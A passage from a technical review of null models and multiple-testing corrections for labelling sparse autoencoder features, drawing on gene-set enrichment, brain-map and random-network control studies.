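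For an SAE feature, the equivalent of new people is new inputs. Suppose that one article repeats a rare word 100 times, and a feature fires just before it each time. A test that treats every token as a separate draw would count 100 pieces of evidence. If the unit is the article, there is only one, which is too little to justify naming the feature. The SAE experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured enrichment against each token's overall frequency in the text, which is a sensible background but doesn't solve this problem. It used four kinds of null (a random direction, a feature with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a feature and a feature that almost never fires), but none was designed to fire in bursts within one article.

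### Competitive and self-contained tests

Goeman and Bühlmann also distinguish tests by their null hypothesis. The null hypothesis of a competitive test is that genes in a set are associated with the phenotype no more often than genes outside it. The null hypothesis of a self-contained test is that no gene in the set is associated with the phenotype. The hypergeometric test is competitive because it compares labelled genes with unlabelled ones.

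Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests that shuffle people between groups, because these give valid p-values when genes are correlated. But they acknowledge that almost every gene set may test as significant when thousands of genes differ. So many genes differ between tumours and healthy tissue, for example, that nearly any set will contain one. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues, 2022) describes a benchmark by Geistlinger and colleagues in which two self-contained methods reported every random gene set with more than 50 genes as significant.

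The same thing happened with the breast cancer signatures. Testing whether a signature predicts survival at all is a self-contained test, and 77% of Venet and colleagues' random signatures passed it. Their remedy was a competitive test, which compared each published signature with random ones. This accounts for how many genes predict survival, but not for correlation within a signature. Genes in a published signature often work together, so their average can land further from zero by chance than an average of unrelated genes. Some of the 18 signatures that beat 95% of random ones may have done so for this reason.

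For SAE features, a test against no association is likely to have the same drawback. Setlur and colleagues found that up to 94% of features were significantly associated with the local shape of the protein chain, though most of the associations were weak. A biologist who wants to name one of these features needs to know whether it follows that shape more closely than other features do. This comparison should preserve the correlations in the data, which simple gene-shuffling fails to do.

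### Ten thousand random brain maps

*Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment* (Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito, 2021) tested how much gene-shuffling distorts results in brain research. Atlases record how active each gene is in each brain region. Researchers take a map of another property, such as the number of connections each region has, and correlate it with each gene's activity map. They then average these correlations within each Gene Ontology category and compare the result with the average for randomly chosen genes.

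Fulcher and colleagues became suspicious because studies of very different brain properties kept finding the same categories. Of 76 published analyses, 19 reported "chemical synaptic transmission". That could be because synapses matter for most things a brain does, or because the method favours the category. To find out, they used maps that had nothing to do with biology:

1. They gave every brain region a random number and repeated this to make 10,000 maps.
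2. They ran the standard analysis on each map, including its correction for multiple testing.
3. For each category, they calculated the share of random maps for which it was significant.
4. For reference, they repeated the analysis after scrambling each gene's map separately, which removes the correlations between genes.

In the reference case, a category was significant for 0.002% of the maps on average. With the real gene data, the average was 1.5% in mice and 1.0% in humans, which is 875 and 582 times the reference rate. These multiples are large partly because the reference rate is close to zero. But at 1.5%, a random map still produced an average of 15 false categories for every 1,000 tested, even after a correction that was supposed to prevent this.

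The false positives were also concentrated in categories that a neuroscientist would hope to find. In mice, "regulation of synaptic plasticity" was significant for 23% of the random maps and "learning" for 20%. The genes within each of these categories tend to be active in the same brain regions, so a random map that happens to resemble one gene's pattern resembles the others too, and the category's average similarity to the map is high. Randomly chosen genes have more varied patterns, so their average stays near zero and the category looks exceptional by comparison. By contrast, "zymogen activation", whose genes have little in common in the brain, was significant for only 0.07% of the maps.

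Real brain maps are also smooth, meaning that neighbouring regions tend to have similar values. When Fulcher and colleagues made their random maps smooth, the average false positive rate rose to 2.8% in mice and 2.2% in humans, and the highest rates reached 37% and 36%. Most categories had fewer false positives with smooth maps, but the average rose because a minority had many more. The genes in that minority vary across the brain on a similar scale to the maps.

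The categories with the highest false positive rates were also the ones that published studies reported most often, as we would expect if many published results were false positives. This doesn't prove that they were, because synaptic genes could be both tightly coordinated and truly related to the brain properties that people study. Fulcher and colleagues accept that the published results aren't necessarily wrong. Gene-shuffling alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

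Fulcher and colleagues propose comparing a gene category's score on the real map with its scores on random maps. This method, called phenotype-shuffling, leaves the genes and their correlations unchanged. They tested it on 14 real maps of connections and cell densities. Gene-shuffling gave at least one significant category for nine of the maps, while random maps did so for one and smooth random maps for none. For the density of oligodendrocytes (cells that insulate nerve fibres), the uncorrected p-value of "aerobic respiration" was 0.0000005 with gene-shuffling, 0.01 with random maps and 0.06 with smooth random maps.

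No categories were significant under the smooth null, perhaps partly because there was too little data. Twelve of the 14 maps covered the mouse cortex, which the atlas divides into just 38 regions, so a real but moderate association would be hard to detect.

Phenotype-shuffling isn't always the stricter choice, either. For the density of inhibitory neurons, it gave 149 significant categories, while gene-shuffling gave eight. Inhibitory neurons follow a broad gradient across the cortex that many genes also follow, so almost any set of genes matches this map better than it matches a random one. The 149 categories do match the map, but most match it no better than a random set of genes would. Reporting them as specific to inhibitory neurons would repeat the mistake of the researchers who trusted any signature that predicts survival.

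### What to shuffle for SAE features

In protein models, the items are residues, and the most obvious correlation is between neighbours. Labels such as domains cover continuous stretches, and many features also fire in runs. Scattering a feature's active residues at random breaks up these runs, which can make an unremarkable overlap look like overwhelming evidence. Suppose a feature fires on 20 consecutive residues of a 400-residue protein, and ten of them fall inside a 20-residue label. If the 20 active residues are scattered at random, ten or more will land inside the label about once in a billion tries. If the whole run is moved along the protein instead, it overlaps the label by at least ten residues in 21 of the 400 possible positions, or about 5%.

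The same problem arises outside proteins. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physical equations and compares their features with concepts that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid destroyed its smoothness, and all the concepts then passed the test easily, so the study rejected this null and used other networks for comparison. Setlur and colleagues shuffled active residues within each protein, which may have caused a milder version of the problem, since helices and strands also come in runs. Jedryszek and colleagues avoided it by sliding the labels.

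*The Platonic Brain* (2026) defines sliding precisely, for models of brain recordings. A sequence Y of n values, shifted by d places, becomes

c_d(Y)[i] = Y[(i − d) mod n]

In a circular shift, values that move past the end reappear at the beginning. The shifted sequence keeps the same values in the same circular order, so it keeps its smoothness, and only its alignment with the other sequence changes. A sequence of n values has n − 1 shifts besides the original, so a researcher can try all of them.

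Sliding works badly when the runs are long relative to the sequence. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that small shifts leave a smooth signal almost unchanged, so the null comparison is still partly aligned. A domain of 180 residues in a protein chain of 300 will overlap its original position by at least 60 residues however far it moves. A feature that detects this domain perfectly might then look unimpressive, and defenders of matching could fairly call the null too harsh. Sliding is better suited to binding sites and short motifs.

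This test also checks only where in a protein a feature fires. Many features seem to detect a family of proteins, so the researcher has to test whether the feature picks out the right proteins too. The researcher could do this by swapping labels between proteins of similar length. Related proteins should be swapped as a group, because otherwise 50 nearly identical sequences would count as 50 independent successes.

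For single-cell models, the closest equivalent of a random brain map is a random direction in the network's activations. A researcher would rank genes by how strongly they activate that direction, take the top 20 and run the usual enrichment test. If the network gives similar activations to genes that are active together, those genes will often reach the top 20 together even though the direction is random. Shuffling gene names would miss this effect. *RumiFold* made a similar comparison, using an untrained dictionary.

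| Network | Background set | What is correlated | What to randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell model | Genes in the input of at least one cell | Genes active in the same cells | The feature's direction |
| Protein model | Residues of the tested proteins | Neighbouring residues and related proteins | The position of whole labels, and their assignment to protein families |
| Language model | Tokens in the tested text | Tokens in the same article | The assignment of labels to whole articles |

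Labels can also be correlated with each other. Different kinds of immune cell often sit in the same part of a tissue, so a feature that responds to immune cells in general will match each kind. Vilars and colleagues therefore calculate how strongly a feature should correlate with a second cell type if it followed only the first. If the feature's correlation with plasma cells is 0.6, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells, the feature's correlation with B cells should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A higher correlation suggests that the feature also responds to B cells directly, and Vilars and colleagues subtract a penalty for the excess. Without the penalty, the best matches for 52 cell types came from only 34 to 43 distinct groups of features, depending on the model. The penalty raised this to 46 to 51, so far fewer groups were the best match for several cell types.

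### A null model that both sides could accept

A null should keep everything that might cause an accidental match and remove only the link between the feature and the label. Sceptics won't accept a null that scatters activity at random, because real artefacts tend to cluster, as the false hits did in Pavlidis and colleagues' simulated fly genomes. Defenders can object to a null that keeps so much of the original pattern that even a correct feature couldn't score above it.

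In practice, a researcher could do the following:

1. Use only the items on which the feature could have fired as the background set.
2. Generate empty features that fire as often as the real one, in runs of similar length and across a similar number of unrelated proteins, cells or articles.
3. Put each empty feature through the complete labelling procedure, including any search for the best label.
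4. Compare the real feature's score with the scores of the empty ones, and report the difference as well as the p-value.
5. Check the null on features whose status is known. About 5% of empty features made in another way should pass at a 5% threshold, and most features known to be genuine should still pass.

The last step matters most for agreement between the two sides, because it replaces an argument about whether a null is fair with a measurement. The hypergeometric test fails this check badly for correlated genes, and sliding would probably fail it for long domains. Fulcher and colleagues used random maps for a check of this kind.

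The main practical objection is the amount of computation required. With 1,000 empty features, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is too large to remain significant after correcting for thousands of labels. Fulcher and colleagues generated 40,000 random scores per category and estimated smaller p-values by fitting a bell curve to them, but they warn that this makes p-values systematically too low. The same empty features can often be reused for many real ones, so a researcher may only have to generate them once for each SAE.

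A researcher can judge how far to trust an SAE's matches in general by comparing how often its features and random directions get significant labels, which doesn't require tiny p-values. In Kendiukhov's atlas, 52.4% of Geneformer's features had a significant label. If random directions got one 10% of the time, a real feature would be at least five times as likely as an empty one to have a label. If they got one 45% of the time, the ratio could be as low as about 1.2, and a label would be little evidence that a feature is real. A high ratio would be hard for either side to dismiss, but defenders of the features could object that a low one might be unfair, because a random direction in a trained network mixes many things the network has learned and so isn't quite empty.

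## How searching many features and labels inflates agreement

A null model that is correct for one feature and one label gives the wrong answer if the researcher tried thousands of pairs and reported the best. Interpretability studies routinely search on this scale, but a reported result such as "this feature detects the Nudix box" includes only one feature and one label. Simon and Zou computed 22 million scores per layer, or 133 million over the six layers of ESM-2. They also chose among 20 SAEs per layer using 135 of the concepts, which added roughly 800 million scores if they used the same five activation thresholds.

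### How quickly a chance match becomes likely

Suppose that none of the pairs is real and that each test has a probability α of producing a match by chance. One test avoids a false match with probability 1 − α, and m independent tests all avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − α)^m

Applied to Simon and Zou's 10,240 features and 433 concepts, with one threshold per pair, the formula gives these probabilities:

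| Tests | α = 0.05 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 433 (one feature, every concept) | almost 100% | 35% | 0.04% |
| 4,433,920 (every feature, every concept) | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98.8% |

The α values are hypothetical, because Simon and Zou used an F1 cut-off, not a p-value. But the last row shows that even a one-in-a-million coincidence should turn up about four times in a single layer. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false match at 5%, each pair would need a p-value below about 0.00000001.

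The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but they often aren't, because labels overlap. In the Gene Ontology, a broad term includes the genes of all the narrower terms below it. Different databases also describe the same biology. Boyle, Aquib and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural language processing of gene descriptions for overrepresentation analysis with GeneTEA* that two popular enrichment tools, g:GOSt and Enrichr, each had four separate gene sets for connexins, a family of proteins that form channels between cells.

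If four labels cover exactly the same genes, they match or fail together. With α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false match is then 5%, not the 18.5% the formula gives, but a chance match produces four false matches at once. Overlap between labels therefore makes errors less frequent than the formula predicts, but more convincing when they happen. One feature in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* matches labels for DNA replication and repair in several databases, and the atlas lists five databases beside it. This is much closer to one confirmation than to five, because the same 20 genes produced all the matches.

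### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni correction tries to prevent even one false match, which is often too strict for a study that expects thousands of real ones. Most enrichment studies instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they declare significant. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the rate at 5% over m tests:

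1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to m.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the limit i × 0.05 ÷ m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Declare that result and every result above it in the list significant.

Here is the procedure for a feature tested against ten labels:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
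| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.050 | No |

The fourth label is the last one with a p-value within its limit, so the first four labels are significant, including the third, whose p-value exceeded its own limit. Without a correction, six labels would have passed at 0.05. The Bonferroni correction would have kept one.

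The limits come from estimating what share of the labels that pass are false. If all ten labels were false, an average of 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them would pass a cut-off of 0.019. Four labels passed, so the estimated false share is 0.19 ÷ 4, or just under 5%. Including the fifth label would raise the estimate to 0.31 ÷ 5, or 6.2%.

The procedure keeps the average share of matches that are false at or below 5% if the p-values are correct and the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together. When labels overlap heavily, that average can come from many searches with no false matches and a few with dozens.

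### What the correction leaves unprotected

A 5% limit on false matches across a whole list doesn't apply to each part of it. Suppose a study reports 950 significant matches, of which 900 are for single amino acids and certainly right, and 50 are for binding sites. The procedure allows about 47 false matches among the 950, so nearly all the binding-site matches could be false without breaking the limit. Easy matches therefore leave room for more false matches among the difficult ones, which are usually what the study is about. A researcher can avoid this by correcting each kind of label separately, but then has to count the kinds as part of the search.

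The correction also covers only the tests the researcher includes. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) ran enrichment analysis on random sets of human genes, using one branch of the Gene Ontology and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and 15% of the sets still had a significant label. When Boyle and colleagues gave Enrichr 110 random gene sets, 69.1% had at least one. Enrichr also uses Benjamini–Hochberg, but searches 130 collections of labels. g:GOSt, which has its own simulation-based correction, returned at least one false label for 46.4%. Pavlidis and colleagues used fewer collections and found 34% for random fly genes, which is consistent with more collections producing more false labels, although the genes and tools differ.

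If each of Enrichr's 130 collections had an independent 5% chance of producing a false label, 99.9% of random gene sets would have received at least one. The real rate was lower, probably in part because the collections overlap. The false labels also clustered, with 1,051 spread over about 76 gene sets, an average of about 14 each. A biologist who saw 14 significant labels for one gene list would be unlikely to suspect that the genes were random.

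Boyle and colleagues' tool, GeneTEA, returned a false label for only one of the 110 sets. It builds a single collection of about 24,000 terms from written descriptions of genes, merges synonyms, and corrects for multiple testing across the whole collection. It also discards any term that matches only one gene on the list, which removes some false matches regardless of the correction. The developers designed the comparison themselves, but it is plausible that GeneTEA returned so few false labels because it corrects for every term searched.

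Researchers can make the same mistake with layers. When Kendiukhov retrained the atlas's SAEs on cells from several tissues, he tested them at four layers. Of 48 transcription factors, 0, 4, 5 and 1 passed at the respective layers, and the atlas compares the best result with the original 3. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, five or more would pass at a single layer about 9% of the time. The best of four independent layers would reach that number about 32% of the time. The layers process the same cells, so the true figure is probably between these two. The atlas calls the improvement marginal, and the search over layers makes it even less impressive.

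Trying several activation thresholds or numbers of top genes also inflates agreement. A researcher who tries top-10, top-20 and top-50 lists but corrects only the p-values from the best one leaves two thirds of the search uncorrected.

The headline figure in many studies is the share of features with at least one match, which is another quantity that the procedure doesn't control. The atlas reports 336,067 significant pairs of features and labels. At a 5% error rate, about 16,800 of them would be false. The atlas counts 43,241 features (52.4%) as annotated. If each false pair fell on a different feature with no true label, 39% of the annotated features would have only a false label. The real share is probably much lower, since a feature with one false label tends to have several, but it could be well above 5%.

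The number of false labels also depends on which tests Kendiukhov corrected together, which he doesn't specify when describing the atlas's method. If he corrected each feature separately, about 5% of features with no real labels would still get at least one label. If he also corrected each of the five databases separately, the figure could rise to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

### A null that searches as widely as the researcher

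The maximum-statistic permutation test deals with the whole search at once, without needing to know how many independent tests it contains:

1. Calculate the score of every pair of feature and label, at every threshold and layer the study considers, and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the data so as to break the link between features and labels but keep everything else.
3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and record only its highest score.
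4. Do this many times, to get a list of the best scores that chance can produce.
5. Accept a real match only if its score is above 95% of the scores on that list.

The p-value for the best real match is (1 + b) ÷ (1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles whose highest score was at least as high as that match's score.

Suppose that chance scores follow a standard normal distribution. A single score would exceed 3 about once in 740 tries. But the highest of 10,000 independent scores would almost certainly exceed 3, and it would exceed 4.4 in 5% of searches. A researcher who reports the best of 10,000 should therefore require a score of about 4.4. If many of the 10,000 are near-copies of each other, the shuffled maxima will be lower, since four identical labels produce the same maximum as one, and the threshold will fall with them.

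The test guards against even one false match, so it misses moderate real ones that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept. It also works poorly when scores have different scales. Scores for rare labels vary more by chance, which can raise the threshold for common labels too. Researchers can reduce this problem by first comparing each score with its own shuffled values.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the test to look for features behind the language model Qwen3-1.7B's tendency to answer open questions, such as "what fascinates you?", in philosophical vocabulary. They compared 1,633 philosophical answers with 1,994 answers to practical questions, such as how to make soup. For each of about 32,000 features in one layer, they calculated the difference in average activation between the two groups. The largest difference was 31.55. They then randomly reassigned the answers to the two groups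 200 times and recorded the largest difference across all features each time. These largest differences averaged 1.43, and 95% of them were between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1 ÷ 201, just under 0.005.

The number of features can't explain a gap this large. But the null doesn't cover the full search, because it doesn't repeat the choice of layer or of the eight words that defined a philosophical answer. The shuffling also treats each answer as independent, although the model gave 100 answers to each question and answers to the same question resemble each other. Keeping all the answers to a question together during the shuffle would set a higher and fairer bar. The test also shows only that some feature distinguishes philosophy from recipes, which is unsurprising. The feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen went on to study most closely wasn't the one with the largest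 difference, though its difference of 11.87 is still far above most of the shuffled maxima.

### Choosing a label on one set of data and scoring it on another

Researchers can also test matches on data they didn't use to find them. Simon and Zou chose feature-label pairs on one half of their proteins and counted only those that passed again on the other half.

Suppose each of the 4,433,920 feature-label pairs in one layer had a 0.1% chance of passing by luck. About 4,434 would pass on the first half of the proteins, but only about four of those would pass again on the second half. The split removes almost all the lucky matches, but the second half still needs a correction for multiple testing. That correction can be much milder because it covers thousands of tests instead of millions.

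Only the score from the second half should appear in the results, because the selection inflates the score from the first half. The three-way split in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also prevents a feature from passing just because the SAE learned a quirk of the test text.

Researchers have to make every choice before they test on the second half of the data. Simon and Zou kept the activation threshold with the highest F1 for each pair, but they don't say whether they chose it again on the test proteins. Doing so would probably have a small effect, since there were only five neighbouring thresholds. A bigger danger is that researchers look at the test result, change the SAE and test again on the same data, which are then no longer independent of their choices. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples of rare labels in each half. Simon and Zou kept only concepts with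 more than 10 labelled regions or more than 1,500 labelled amino acids in the first half, because a score based on three examples would mean little.

Finding matches in one half of the data and testing them on the other half filters out chance matches, but it doesn't remove a persistent bias. A label so common that almost any feature matches it will match again in the second half.

An informal 2026 experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how agreement can be inflated. The experimenter read facts such as a person's native language from the model's activations and accepted a proposed fact only if other facts in a large database supported it. This test accepted 55 proposed native languages, all of them correct. When the experimenter instead proposed "French" for everybody, the test accepted 63 proposals, and 88.9% were correct. Most of this accuracy seems to have come from the database,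 which rejected "French" for people with few connections to France. Reading the activations may still have helped, because a method that is right 88.9% of the time would get 55 out of 55 only about once in 600 tries.

Two more results from the same experiment disappeared under wider nulls. In one, the experimenter searched about 396,000 neurons for individual ones that write programming expressions, and found good candidates for all 13 expressions tested. None of 500 random directions did as well, but 500 was too few for a fair comparison. If one random direction in 100,000 looks like a good candidate, 500 draws will usually contain none, while 396,000 will contain about four. When the experimenter drew as many random directions as there were neurons, the random directions did about as well as the neurons.

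In the other, 41 features of an SAE matched a category such as "human" with at least 90% precision on held-out text, as did 23 random directions. High precision was easy to reach because "human" made up 63% of the test examples. A stricter test required each feature to beat the best of 24,576 random directions, one for every feature in the SAE, and none did. That isn't good evidence that the features were meaningless, because the stricter test changed several other things and each feature had only about eight usable examples. A positive control would have shown whether any genuine feature could pass the stricter test.

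### Language models as a further search

When a language model names a feature, it can choose any phrase it can write. Nobody can count those options, so there is no m to use in a multiple-testing correction. Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, asked three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4, to summarise 70 gene sets. They told the models to include only statistically over-represented terms, but the models often returned other terms too. Small changes in the instructions also gave radically different lists. A researcher who rewords the instructions until the name looks sensible is therefore searching again, usually without reporting it.

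Hu and colleagues tested how often the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives a name to a set of genes with nothing in common. They told it to answer "System of unrelated proteins" with zero confidence if it found no common function. It did so for 87% of random gene sets and named the other 13%. For real Gene Ontology sets, it gave a name with medium or high confidence in 98% of cases. In the abstract, they describe the random sets as yielding zero confidence, which is true of most but not all.

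These rates suggest that GPT-4 was at least seven times as likely to name a real set as a random one, a ratio about as good as that of enrichment analysis on the same sets. However, GPT-4's training data probably covered many of the Gene Ontology's groupings. GPT-4 gave confident names to only 44% of gene lists from experiments, which are more like an SAE feature's top genes, and for those lists the ratio could be as low as 3.4. Other models did worse, and Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct gave confident names to random sets.

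A later test gave a much less favourable result. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, asked GPT-4o for up to five functions for each of 4,146 gene sets, then gradually replaced the genes with random ones. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the real sets to 0.69 for completely random ones. It hardly ever declined to answer, supplying at least 99% of the five possible names per set at every stage. The instructions were different from those in the GPT-4 test, and a request for up to five functions encourages a model to find some, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4. The refusals in Hu and colleagues' study may have depended as much on their instructions as on the model.

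Tan and colleagues address this by testing each proposed name separately. They convert the name's description and a description of every gene into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then check whether the genes in the set are closer to the name than other genes are. In their results, 83.2% of the names for real sets passed, compared with 6.4% for random sets. The test separates real sets from random ones far better than the model's own confidence does, but 6.4% is the rate per name. With five names per set, the share of random sets with at least one accepted name could be between 6.4% and 32%, depending on how much the names overlap.

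GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models are better at declining to answer in at least one related task. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with instructions that allowed the answer "NA". GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5% of the time, while the worst model, a small version of Llama 3.2, declined only 8% of the time. But recognising that a species doesn't exist is easier than recognising that 20 real genes have no common function. Each of those genes has its own literature, so a more knowledgeable model may be better at finding a connection between them, including an accidental one.

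The safest approach is to treat the name a model gives a feature as a hypothesis and test it on new data. Simon and Zou's test of Claude's descriptions did this, but Claude also received database information about the new proteins, so even a vague description might have helped it identify the right protein family. Giving Claude the description of a different but similar feature would show how much its accuracy depended on having the right description.

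## Whether agreement depends on what the network learned

A match can pass every correction for chance without reflecting anything the network learned. The pattern may already have been in the input, or the method of analysis may have imposed it. To test for this, researchers repeat the analysis on a network that never learned the task, or with an SAE whose directions are random. If the matches are just as good, training didn't produce them.

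This kind of check became well known through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image models with random ones and found that some kinds of map still looked plausible, as an edge detector's output would. A year later, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them, and it may also have memorised real labels, such as parts of speech.

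### What each control can rule out

Adebayo and colleagues changed the network, while Hewitt and Liang changed the labels, so a finding could pass one check and fail the other. Most of the controls below come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In the table, embeddings are the numbers a network looks up for each token before its first layer, and a block is one transformer layer.

| Control | What it leaves intact | What an equally good match would mean |
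|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | The input and the architecture | The match doesn't need training |
| Random weights except in the embeddings | Also the learned embeddings | The match doesn't need anything the later layers learned |
| Random weights in one block | Everything the other blocks learned | The match doesn't need that block |
| Random rotation of the activations | All the information, and all distances between activations | The match doesn't depend on the network's individual units |
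| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by then | The match arose earlier in training |
| Random dictionary | The trained network | The match doesn't need the SAE's learned directions |
| Arbitrary labels | The network and the input | The probe can memorise labels |

A rotation is a good control for a claim about a single unit but a poor one for an SAE retrained after the rotation, because the new SAE can learn the rotated directions.

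The choice of control can change the conclusion. One experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. Probes on the embeddings, before any layer had run, explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far larger than chance would produce.

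Most of the information the probes found about where places are was already in Pythia's embeddings. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have missed this and might have concluded that Pythia's layers work out the locations. Training produced the embeddings too, so the result still depends on what Pythia learned, but much less on what its layers compute.

### A significance test with random networks

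One random network could be unusual, so the appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that uses many:

1. Choose a number T that measures how good the finding is, such as a probe's accuracy or the number of labels that at least one feature matches.
2. Calculate T for the trained network.
3. Generate B random networks with the same architecture and repeat the whole analysis on each, including the training of any probe or SAE.
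4. Count the random networks whose T is at least as high as the trained network's.

The p-value is (1 + b) ÷ (1 + B), as in the maximum-statistic test. Here b is the number of random networks counted in step 4.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. With a single shuffled network, as in Simon and Zou's control, it is 0.5, although a difference between thousands of matches and none is convincing without a p-value.

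The test takes a lot of computation for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so a test with 100 random networks would take 50 days of processor time for a single layer. A low p-value also shows only that the trained network did better than the random ones, possibly by a trivial amount, so the size of its lead is more informative.

### Random language models with describable features

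Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared five versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the trained model, and the second was the model before training. In the third and fourth, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings. The fifth, a noise control, kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding at each occurrence, so the network's input no longer identified the token.

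For each version, they trained SAEs at several layers and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model read text on which a feature fired and described the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in a set of examples.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped. The noise control scored close to guessing, so the test doesn't give high scores to everything. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

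Model size may matter because the larger models' dictionaries have more features. Heap and colleagues made each dictionary 64 times as large as the model's list of activations, which gives 32,768 features for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries have room for a separate feature for every token. This explanation is a guess, and Heap and colleagues report some evidence against it, since changing the dictionary size didn't alter their findings for one of the smaller models.

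They also found that the trained and random models had different features, even where their scores were similar. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, and most of each feature's activation fell on one or a few tokens.

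The automated score measures how well a short description fits a feature, so a simple feature can score well even if the network didn't learn it. For example, a feature that fires only on the word "river" is easy to describe, and the description will predict its activity almost perfectly. An abstract feature in a trained model may even score lower because it is harder to put into words.

A random network can have such features because a random layer doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose that an activation x is the sum of two features, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. If a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is

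Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂)

The same two features remain with the same strengths but in new directions, and an SAE can find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can also produce activations that look more like a sum of a few features than the input does. They leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

### Random language models and fixed labels

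Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, compared the trained Pythia-1B with its untrained starting state. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on one layer of each and ran several tests:

- Sparse probing finds the features that differ most between texts with and without a label, such as biographies of nurses, and measures how well those features alone predict the label in new texts. The SAEs from the trained model did much better.
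- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. It removes features related to gender and measures whether the classifier becomes better at recognising the profession. The SAEs from the trained model again did much better.
- In automated interpretability, they scored only slightly higher.
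- Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and measures how much more this harms the probe for dentists than the probes for other classes. Here the SAEs from the random model did better.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the last result. Probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with, so changes in their accuracy aren't comparable with changes in the accuracy of probes on the trained model. Single-word features could also improve results on this test, since removing a feature for the word "dentist" would hardly affect a probe for accountants.

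The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the quality of descriptions is a poor way to tell trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues did find a clear difference between the two when they used fixed labels.

Even with fixed labels, a random language model retains a lot of information. A probe using all the activations was right 94% of the time on the trained Pythia-1B and 84% on the random one. If guessing is right half the time on these tasks, as Korznikov and colleagues state, the random model kept 34 of the trained model's 44 percentage points above chance. The labels concern professions, product types, languages and news topics, which a reader could often guess from a few words in any order.

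### Planted features that most SAEs miss

Even in a well-trained network, an SAE might not find the features that the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this first on artificial activations, whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together with random strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, on these activations. For each of the original directions, they calculated the cosine similarity with the closest SAE feature, where 1 means the two point the same way.

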